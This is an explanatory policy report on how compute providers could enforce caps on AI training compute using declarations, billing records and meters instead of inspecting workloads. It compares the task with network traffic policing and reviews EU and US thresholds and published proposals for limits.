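# Enforcing limits on AI training compute without inspecting workloads

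## What a compute cap is and what a provider can see

A compute cap limits how much computation, or "compute", a developer may use to train an AI model. Compute appeals to rule-makers because it comes from physical machines. A few companies make the chips, the chips sit in large buildings, and somebody pays for every hour they run. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them.

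Enforcing a cap requires knowing how much computation a developer has used. An enforcer could read the developer's code, data and model, but developers guard these closely. It could instead rely on what the developer declares before a job, a meter on the machines, and readings such as power draw. No complete scheme of this second kind appears to exist, though researchers have proposed many of the parts, and data centres already run some of them for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest accounts of what cloud providers can know about their customers' work.

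### Training runs and why they need so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training determines their values. A program feeds the model a batch of text or images, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge general dataset. They then refine it with smaller datasets and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards success. A training run is one such job from start to finish.

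Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The weights stay fixed.

A large model needs too much memory to be trained on one chip. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI computation), has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights would fill 25 of these chips before training began. Finishing the training in a reasonable time takes far more chips, so developers split a run across thousands of them. Each chip has its own slice of the data or its own part of the model, and the chips must keep exchanging results so that they all work from the same updated weights. Because slow links leave expensive hardware idle, training a large system required chips housed together when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

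Inference depends less on the connections between machines than training does. One machine or a small group can handle a request without exchanging data with the rest, so a company can serve its users from sites on several continents. Inference can still use an enormous number of chips in total, so a customer who rents many chips is not necessarily training a model.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A rule can limit either the total or the rate.

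Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs achieve only a fraction of that speed, called utilization, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 34% utilization, which Heim and colleagues assume, one H100 would need about 9,400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would need 90 days. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 for the same job. They seem to have assumed a slower chip, because 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

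### Thresholds that trigger duties

A compute cap requires a company to stop when it reaches a set amount of compute. Most compute figures in AI law are instead reporting thresholds, which place duties on companies that cross them.

The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of this kind, which triggers extra duties but does not forbid training runs that exceed it, even by a factor of a hundred. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The developer can use the notice to argue that the model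 falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. Otherwise the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The European duty to notify already applies at the planning stage because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers who can forecast their total compute well enough to notify a regulator can probably also declare it to the provider that rents them the machines.

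The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The July text still uses the same figure.

The American threshold was ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which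 American cloud companies would report training runs by foreign customers. Until the department set its own definition, those runs counted only if they took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that could reach 10^20 per second.

Under those two thresholds, a foreign customer could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster below 10^20 operations per second, and the provider would have had nothing to report. It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, but 38,000 can finish a 10^26-operation run in 90 days.

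The order also gave nobody the power to halt a training run because of its size. Heim and colleagues found that the government could make providers cut off foreign customers only over a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity, and that no explicit authority covered the training of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capabilities). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Its successor in this field, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up voluntary channels between government and developers but imposes no new mandatory rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*.

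American states have moved faster, also with disclosure rules. California has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Limits on computation are rarer, though the US government issued one on rented computing power in November 2026.

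Reviving the old American threshold of 10^26 operations as a cap would not necessarily restrain anyone. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so the cap would not have affected most of a leading developer's releases that year.

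### Developer, provider, regulator

Enforcement from outside involves three parties. The developer trains the model. The compute provider runs the data centre and supplies computing power, either to outside customers or to its own AI teams. The regulator sets the rule and acts on breaches. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to an airline, which checks passengers' identities, keeps records and can refuse boarding, or to a bank, which watches for illicit transfers. This arrangement appeals to regulators because there are few large providers, and the few customers worth watching can be identified by the size of their rentals. It is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company stands between the developer and the regulator.

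Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. Securing means protecting models and data from theft with locks, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. They think the usual measures hold off opportunists but would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. Record keeping means retaining information about who used what and for how long, which providers already do for billing. Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to compare the customer's claims with what the machines are doing. If a developer declared several small models that together used as much computation as one very large one, the provider would check whether the pattern of use matched that claim and flag it if it did not. Enforcing ranges from slowing a job down to closing the account.

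A cap depends mainly on the last three. Heim and colleagues wrote with reporting rules in mind, but they come close to describing a cap when they suggest that providers might block or pause a run whose total compute "exceeds the limit permitted by present approvals". This is technically easy because providers already ration and cut off access. Heim and colleagues found that the missing pieces were institutional: formal rules on who may use compute at what scale, a channel between providers and regulators, and a settled division of authority between industry and government.

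### What each kind of record reveals

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and also read published privacy policies. They sort what a provider could know into levels, from account details down to the customer's own program.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
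| Billing records | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip readings | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | The program, the training data, the training settings | No | Providers do not normally look |

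A provider can use billing records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used, without measuring activity on the machines. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days, those chips could perform only about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, even running at full rated speed the whole time. The customer therefore could not have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run on them. The records are also hard to fake, because the provider itself assigns the machines. However, they give only an upper limit on compute and don't show what the work was for.

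Cluster and chip readings help with both gaps. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests they are working on the same job. Thousands of accelerators that stay evenly busy for weeks, with little traffic to the internet, look more like training than like a service answering the public. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale pre-training from large-scale inference and to estimate the computation used.

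Identity is the weak point of a per-developer cap. A developer with three convincing company names has three allowances, and of a provider's records, customer records are the easiest for customers to falsify. Another problem is that the European rule counts the cumulative computation behind a model, whereas a provider sees machines and hours. The invoices would look the same whether two rentals six months apart produced two separate models or the second continued training the half-trained weights from the first.

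### Where content inspection begins

Content inspection starts at the bottom row of the table, with reading the code, data, weights or settings. A counter on an accelerator can show how many instructions the chip has executed without showing what they computed. A developer can estimate its own total compute at roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. An outsider would have to inspect the workload to learn the model's size and the quantity of data, so a provider that doesn't inspect it has to estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run.

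Heim and colleagues concede that some chip-level readings could expose details of a customer's data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader worry that hardware monitoring built to watch the largest developers could also be used for unreasonable surveillance of people with legitimate uses for the same chips.

Developers resist inspection because the material to be inspected accounts for most of their company's value. Anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and some compute providers build competing models. Providers also have reasons to resist. Their terms of service generally bar them from accessing customer data without permission, except to keep the cluster running or when legally compelled, and many of their customers are abroad. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 National Intelligence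 Law, which obliges citizens and companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and to American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A foreign developer could reasonably assume that its provider's government can obtain anything the provider can read.

Providers may eventually be able to check a job's content without reading it. Recent accelerators such as the H100 have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as whether it used a particular dataset, while keeping everything else hidden. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had fully validated this in commercial operation, and that its use for auditing training runs, including how much compute they used, was even less explored.

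Even what a provider can tell from outside a workload is less settled than the table suggests. Reuel and colleagues list classifying workloads, verifying them and enforcing limits on compute use as open technical problems. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic, but mostly about large, recognisable jobs, and they accept that the task gets harder when a customer tries to hide what it is doing.

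## How networks police traffic, and how compute differs

Telephone and internet companies have enforced limits for decades without reading what their customers send. The customer agrees to a rate, the network operator measures traffic where it enters the network, and equipment there delays, downgrades or discards anything above that rate. A provider that used declarations and meters to enforce a compute cap would be doing something similar.

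The analogy breaks down in several places. Heim and colleagues mention telecoms companies alongside airlines and banks, but they are referring to laws that require those companies to keep records of customers' activities, not to traffic policing.

### The traffic contract

A network cuts data into small blocks called packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the addresses and other details the equipment needs to deliver it, and a payload, which is a piece of the message.

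Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), a 1990s technology with fixed-size packets called cells, had an unusually explicit agreement between customer and operator. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard *Broadband Integrated Services Digital Network (B-ISDN)* (1995) sets out the procedure, following Recommendation I.371 of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms.

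Before a connection opens, the customer declares the highest rate at which it will send cells and the quality of service it wants, such as how many lost cells it can accept. The contract also includes a timing tolerance, because equipment along the way can bunch cells together even if the customer spaced them properly. The operator then applies admission control, accepting the connection only if the whole route has room for it and for the connections already running. Once the connection opens, the operator monitors it for breaches, and if the customer exceeds the declared rate, the operator no longer owes it the promised quality. The customer can ask to renegotiate at any point.

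The 1995 standard covered only peak rates. Its second edition, ETSI's *Broadband Integrated Services Digital Network (B-ISDN)* (1997), added a sustainable rate and a tolerance for bursts, which suits customers whose traffic is uneven. ITU (2004) kept this design in a later edition of I.371.

The 1995 standard also sets four conditions for anything a customer must declare: the customer has to understand it, it has to help the network allocate capacity, and the network has to be able to check it and enforce it. These conditions work well for compute. A declaration of 5,000 H100s for 30 days meets all four, since the provider assigns the machines and can take them back. A declaration of 10^25 FLOP is harder to check, because the provider has to estimate how hard the chips worked. If a customer declares that a job is inference, a provider that doesn't read the code can check this only indirectly,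 from how the machines behave.

### Metering the flow

The internet has a looser version of the same arrangement, described in *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998). A classifier reads header fields, such as the source and destination addresses, to pick out the traffic that an agreement covers. A meter compares that traffic with a profile, typically a rate and a burst size (how much may arrive at once). Packets within the profile go through. The operator can queue excess packets until they conform, discard them, mark them for worse treatment further on, or forward them unchanged and record the excess.

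Most of this work happens at the edge of the network, and none of it requires reading packet payloads. Equipment in the core only has to read the mark on each packet, so it needs no record of individual customers. Blake and colleagues add that a network must assume incoming traffic may break the agreement, even when the sender was supposed to have checked it.

A compute provider's billing records show which account used which machines and for how long, much as a packet's header shows where it came from and where it is going. But a packet with a false destination address goes to the wrong place, so the sender has a reason to get it right. A customer has no such reason to label a training job accurately, because the job runs just as well when labelled as inference.

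### The token bucket

Networks often meter traffic with a token bucket, in which each token is permission to send one byte. Tokens enter the bucket at the agreed rate until it is full, and each packet that passes uses up as many tokens as it has bytes. A customer who has sent little for a while can therefore send a short burst, but can't exceed the agreed rate for long.

*A Single Rate Three Color Marker* (Heinanen and Guerin, 1999) specifies a version with two buckets, here called the main bucket and the reserve. Both start full. New tokens go to the main bucket, or to the reserve when the main bucket is full. If the main bucket has enough tokens for an arriving packet, the meter marks the packet green and removes those tokens. If only the reserve has enough, the meter marks the packet yellow and removes the tokens from the reserve. Otherwise, it marks the packet red and removes no tokens.

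Suppose the agreed rate is 10,000 bytes per second, the main bucket holds 6,000 tokens and the reserve holds 3,000. The customer sends 1,500-byte packets.

| Time | Event | Result | Main bucket afterwards | Reserve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Eight packets arrive together | 4 green, 2 yellow, 2 red | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 3,000 tokens have dripped in; three packets arrive | 2 green, 1 red | 0 | 0 |
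| 0.9 s | The customer has sent nothing for 0.6 s | – | 6,000 | 0 |
| 1.2 s | The customer has sent nothing for another 0.3 s | – | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The meter only assigns colours to packets, and the operator decides how the network treats each colour. In Heinanen and Guerin's example, the network discards red packets, carries yellow ones if it has room and carries green ones with a low chance of loss.

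OMNeT++'s *SingleRateThreeColorMeter*, which documents a network simulator's version of this meter, puts the upper bound on green traffic over any period at the rate multiplied by the time, plus the size of the main bucket. In the example, that is 16,000 bytes in one second and 864,006,000 bytes in a day, so the burst allowance matters a great deal over a second but hardly at all over a day. The total has no limit and keeps growing for as long as the connection stays open.

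### The European rule against monitoring content

In the European Union, internet providers must manage ordinary traffic without reading it. Article 3(3) of *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) requires them to treat all traffic equally but allows "reasonable traffic management". Such measures "shall not monitor the specific content" and must last no longer than necessary. They must also be transparent, proportionate, non-discriminatory and based on technical rather than commercial needs.

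In its 2020 guidelines, BEREC, the body that brings together the EU's telecoms regulators, distinguished the specific content of traffic from its headers, which operators may read. Specific content means the payload, such as the text, pictures and video that users send. BEREC also told regulators not to accept encryption by itself as a reason for treating traffic differently, so customers can hide their content without losing service.

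The ban has exceptions, however. A provider may block or slow particular content when necessary to comply with the law, protect the network's security, or deal with impending, temporary or exceptional congestion. According to BEREC, the ban on monitoring content does not apply to measures under these exceptions.

The regulation covers internet access, not rented accelerators, but a lawmaker could copy its distinction between measuring traffic and reading its content. A provider that stopped a training run because of a legal cap would be in much the same position as an internet provider that blocks a website under a court order, a case in which the European ban on inspecting content does not apply. A law that copied Article 3(3) with its exceptions would therefore still allow content inspection, unless the cap itself forbade it.

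The European rule may soon change. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would take over the open-internet provisions, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Today, the European Commission published a proposal for a Regulation* (2026). The 2015 regulation opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it. *Digital Networks Act* (2026), an analysis by the digital-rights group epicenter.works, found that the proposal drops 18 of the 19 recitals on net neutrality, including Recital 10, under which reasonable traffic management does not require monitoring of content. In March, however, government delegations in the Council of the EU welcomed the preservation of "core net neutrality principles". The proposal was still before Parliament in late October, when Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, criticised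 the lead negotiator's report on it.

### Why a rate limit is not enough

Networks police rates because congestion depends on current traffic, and a burst takes up no capacity once it has passed. ETSI defines congestion as a state in which the network cannot deliver the agreed performance. The European regulation treats recurring congestion as a reason to build more capacity.

Training is cumulative, so the weights at the end of a run reflect all the computation that went into them, however slowly the developer did it. A developer running at a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and 10^27 FLOP after about 3.2 years, without ever exceeding the limit.

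A regulator could lower the limit to 10^18 FLOP/s, but that would only make the developer wait ten times as long. It would also block harmless work. That rate is about 1,000 H100s at full rated speed, so a customer who wanted 5,000 of them for a week would exceed the limit, even though the job could use at most about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of 10^26.

A cap on training therefore needs a running total. In token-bucket terms, the bucket starts with 10^26 tokens and is never refilled. Because the refill rate is zero, the formula for the upper bound reduces to the size of the bucket.

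The closest thing networks sell to a cap on training compute is a data plan with a fixed volume, which the European regulation permits. But a monthly plan's allowance renews, which would be a serious flaw in a cap on training a model. A developer with a new allowance of 10^26 FLOP every January could use up one allowance by the end of December and continue training the same model the next day.

The rate limit is still useful alongside the limit on total compute, because it gives the enforcer time. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a customer can use at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so a provider that read its meters once a month would see every run at least three times before it reached 10^26 FLOP. Without a rate limit, a customer with 380,000 H100s at 34% utilization could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in nine days, between two readings.

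### What happens to the excess

The difference between rates and totals also affects the remedies. Each way a network can handle excess traffic has a rough equivalent for a training job, but most of these would not change the total compute used. The pairings in this table are inferences from the network standards.

| Network remedy | Rough equivalent for a training job | Effect on total computation |
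|---|---|---|
| Delay the packets | Run the job on fewer chips | None; it finishes later |
| Mark them as low priority | Run the job only on idle machines | None; it finishes later |
| Forward them and record the excess | Let the job continue and report it | None |
| Discard them | Stop the job | Holds the total, unless the job resumes elsewhere |
| Close the connection | Close the account | The same |

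Forwarding excess traffic and recording it is much like applying a reporting threshold to compute. Enforcing a cap on compute requires stopping the job or closing the account.

Discarding packets works on a network because the loss is small and temporary. The sender's software detects the missing packet, resends it and usually slows down. If traffic has eased by then, the second copy does no harm.

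A stopped training job can also resume, because developers regularly save its state in a file called a checkpoint. For a run on 38,000 H100s at 34% utilization with a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop would waste at most 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.05% of a 10^26 FLOP run. The developer therefore loses little computation if the provider stops a run by mistake. But if the developer can take the checkpoint to another provider, even a justified stop only delays the run.

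Mistakes are more serious for compute than for networks. ETSI accepts that any policing mechanism will sometimes penalize customers who comply and miss others who don't. It measures this error as the share of cells that break the contract minus the share that the mechanism acts against. If 5% of a customer's cells are over the limit and the mechanism acts against 3%, the result is +2 percentage points, and the mechanism is too lenient. If it acts against 6%, the result is −1, and it is acting against cells that should have passed. A network operator can tolerate small errors in either direction because each affects only a few cells, whereas a compute provider makes one decision about a run that may have taken months to plan.

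### Bytes and FLOP

Even counting bytes requires a rule about which ones to include. Heinanen and Guerin's meter counts each packet's internet header but not the extra header that a particular type of link adds. For a 1,500-byte packet sent over Ethernet, the usual technology for office networks, leaving out the extra header changes the count by about 1%. Once the parties agree on the rule, a router can count exactly.

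The number of chips a FLOP limit allows can vary severalfold depending on how the rule counts operations. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s allows about 10,100 H100s if the rule counts their rated speed, but about 29,700 if it counts the speed they achieve at 34% utilization. Precision also matters, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A rule that counted every operation equally would count more compute against a developer who switched to 8-bit operations, even if the finished model were the same.

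A provider that doesn't inspect the workload also has to estimate how much compute it uses. A 10% error on a total of 10^26 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold for a model with systemic risk. A compute cap would therefore need tolerances. ETSI recognised in 1995 that uncertain readings call for them, but left their definition to further study.

### Splitting the work

A network customer gains nothing by dividing its traffic into many small connections if the operator meters them together. Under ETSI's standard, an operator can police a customer's whole path through the network and ignore the individual connections inside it. A compute provider could do the same by keeping one total for each customer instead of one for each job.

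This stops working when the customer uses more than one company. Someone with two internet connections can send twice as much, but each operator only has to protect its own links, so neither needs to know about the other. Two video calls on separate networks also don't combine into anything larger. But a developer can train a model with one provider and then move the partly trained weights to the next, so ten jobs of 10^25 FLOP can produce one model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Each provider would see only a tenth of the computation.

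Networks partly solve this problem. Heinanen and Guerin's meter can take account of the colour that an earlier network gave a packet, and it never upgrades that colour, so a yellow packet can stay yellow or turn red but can't become green. Checkpoints have no such mark, and a provider that receives a file of weights can't tell from its size whether 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP went into it.

### Who sits at the boundary, and why they would enforce

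Traffic policing depends on a boundary between the customer and the network operator. Customers own their computers, but to reach anyone else they have to send packets through the operator's equipment, which meters them. Traffic that stays inside a company's own offices never reaches the meter, and the operator has no need to measure it because it can't congest the operator's links. Training inside a developer's own data centre doesn't cross a metered boundary either, but it counts towards a compute cap just as much as training on rented machines.

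The parties also have different motives. A network operator polices its customers for its own sake and theirs, because one customer who floods a link degrades service for everyone else on it. Customers who keep to the contract get the quality they paid for, and they will soon complain about slow service if the operator neglects its meters. A compute provider that enforces a cap turns away paying work to protect people who are not its customers. If it lets a run exceed the limit, the developer is pleased and the provider's other customers notice nothing, so a regulator would have to go looking for the violation.

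## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

A compute cap could limit the computation used to develop a single model, the computing power a company has available, the total computation it performs in a year, or the share of that computation that goes into developing new models. The choice determines which records a regulator needs and how a developer could keep advancing without breaking the rule.

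### Four quantities to limit

Suppose a company has a million H100s and runs them at 34% utilization. In a year they perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. The limits in this table are invented for illustration, and the other columns show what the company could still do in a year under each limit.

| Limit | Largest single model it could train | Total it could spend on development |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP per model | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP |
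| 10^20 FLOP/s of installed capacity | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10^27 FLOP per company per year | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 5% of the company's compute on development | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

Enforcing a limit per model requires tracking every job that contributed to the model's weights, including jobs at other providers. The limit doesn't restrict how many models a company trains, so a company could train a hundred at 10^26 FLOP each, or spend the same compute on experiments that make its next model better without making it bigger. The limit also doesn't cover computation after training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason better by computing for longer when they answer.

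Installed capacity is the easiest of the four to measure, because an enforcer only has to count accelerators and look up their rated speed. But limiting capacity doesn't limit total compute, which grows for as long as the machines run. A capacity limit also treats all work alike, so a company with a popular product could reach it just by serving customers.

For a company-wide total, the enforcer adds up the company's compute use across every provider and every data centre it owns, without sorting jobs by model or purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the computing that improves AI capabilities, so that a law or voluntary commitment could restrict it. They point out that counting all of an AI company's work would be simple, hard to game and effective, but they prefer a narrower definition because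 it would let companies use the rest of their compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. A company-wide total could even backfire, since a company could turn customers away and put the whole year's allowance into one model.

A limit on the development share closes off that option, but the enforcer has to know what every job is for. The amount of development compute it permits also grows as the company adds chips. In the example, 5% of the machines is 50,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 69 days. If the company bought a second million chips, it could finish the same run in half the time and still comply.

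### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Four of these, all published in 2025, give numerical limits: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table gives the values as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. Activity above the strict limits would be illegal, while activity above only the lower limits would need a licence or, in Scher and colleagues' proposal, monitoring.

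| Proposal | Strict limit on total compute | Strict limit on speed | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | – | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

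The strict limits on total compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 34% utilization, about 380 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, while 10^27 FLOP takes about 380,000. The lowest limit would therefore apply to runs that a start-up could do on rented machines, and the highest to runs that only the largest companies could attempt.

The proposals also differ in how much of today's AI development they would allow. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would rule out the tens of models that were due to cross the European threshold this year. The 10^27 FLOP caps would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models and left room for their training compute to grow at least tenfold.

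If a proposal limits both total compute and speed, one limit may constrain developers much more than the other. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to the machines that train a model, it would usually be the main constraint, because a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 3.2 years and few developers would train for that long. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so the same run would take 116 days, and developers could easily reach the limit on total compute.

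The monitoring levels in Scher and colleagues' proposal are better matched. Sixteen H100s at 34% utilization would take about three weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP but almost six years to reach the ban at 10^24, so monitoring would begin long before a violation was possible. Their separate limit on post-training would also restrict further work on existing models, including those above a new cap that were trained before it took effect. *A Narrow Path* deals with the same problem by requiring a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute they use.

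### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, proposed limiting the share of compute that American companies use for development. The group calls its ideas tentative. The proposal followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing the automation of AI research.

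Under the main version, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for inference for outside customers (external inference). At least another 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, or to safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because safety research can also improve capabilities, the group assumes in its forecasts that it adds the equivalent of another 5%.

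A regulator could adjust the percentages. If it required 100% external inference, the rule would amount to a pause, since any compute that customers didn't use would have to sit idle. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the arrangement worked.

The proposal requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Much research is both, and the company knows more about it than any outsider. A company that must publish its results and code gains little from disguising capabilities research as safety work, because it pays for the computing and its competitors get the benefit. The proposal allows some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. AI Futures Project concedes that if companies have to publish too much, they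 may keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

The 70% rule has a different loophole. An outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and then sell the data back to the company. This would count as external inference, but it would help build the next model. The company could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from external use. It expects that companies might generate data for later training even during a complete pause.

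Metering can't show whether a company keeps these promises. Suppose it runs the same model on two clusters, using one to answer customers' questions and the other to write practice problems for the next model or run AI agents that do the company's own research. Both clusters are performing inference, so their chips, power draw and hours of use could be identical. They differ in who sent the requests and what happened to the answers. An auditor needs to see the company's internal records to check this, and to confirm that customer data didn't end up in a training set. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee, who could see much more than a compute provider can.

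Some of this access may be voluntary. Compute allocation is one of three measures that Anthropic published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work took 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. Under the 70% and 25% minimums, safety would take at least 83% of the compute left after serving customers. These percentages may be of slightly different totals, and one week may not be typical, but a company in Anthropic's position would have to reorganise most of its research. It might also have trouble filling a quarter of its machines with useful safety experiments,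 which usually need less compute than training large models.

Such a cut might still slow development less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the previous step. It reports an estimate that the leading American labs' 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese labs should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. At the same rate, a tenfold cut in development compute would set a company back about 11 months.

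AI Futures Project raises a related concern that fixed percentages would provide most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak. The group thinks delay is most valuable later, when more capable AI is automating research and the risks are higher.

### Which computation counts

A limit per model needs a rule about which computation belongs to the model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that contributes directly to changes in the final model's weights unless the rules specifically exempt it. In doubtful cases, they suggest counting computation if it directly updates the weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

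Pre-training plainly counts as training compute. So does reinforcement learning, including the computation the model performs while attempting tasks, because its attempts depend on what it has learned so far. For example, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

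Post-training has taken a smaller share of compute in language models. Erben and colleagues estimate that a round of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. They say they wouldn't have predicted such a shift a year earlier, which is one reason they count compute by default instead of listing techniques one by one.

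Synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, is harder to classify. While refining its Tülu 405B model, the Allen Institute for AI had several models answer prompts and another model grade the answers. Other developers could reuse those answers and grades, so Erben and colleagues' test excludes the computation that produced them but counts the computation used to train Tülu on them.

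This exemption is reasonable for a reporting threshold, but it would leave a large gap in a cap. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to have an existing model write high-quality training text, and none of that compute would count towards the new model as long as other models could use the text too. The EU AI Act's own explanatory text is broader, covering "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment", which could include generating such text.

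Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, raises the same difficulty. Erben and colleagues count the computation the existing model uses to supply its probabilities for each possible next word while the new model trains. If the existing model instead writes out a set of answers beforehand, those answers are a reusable dataset, and the exemption for synthetic data seems to apply. In both cases, the computation that originally trained the existing model appears not to count, because it changed a different set of weights.

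By contrast, when a developer continues training an earlier model, all of the earlier computation should count, because it shaped weights that are still in the new model. Developers also sometimes merge two separately trained models by combining their weights. Erben and colleagues warn that adding the two compute totals would overstate the merged model's capabilities, which don't rise in proportion. Counting compute this way might then discourage a useful technique.

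Erben and colleagues' proposal also lets developers leave minor operations out of detailed records if together these take less than 20% of the total. They consider this harmless because legal thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. The omission matters more for a cap, because a developer that could leave out 20% of its total could use 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP under a nominal limit of 10^26.

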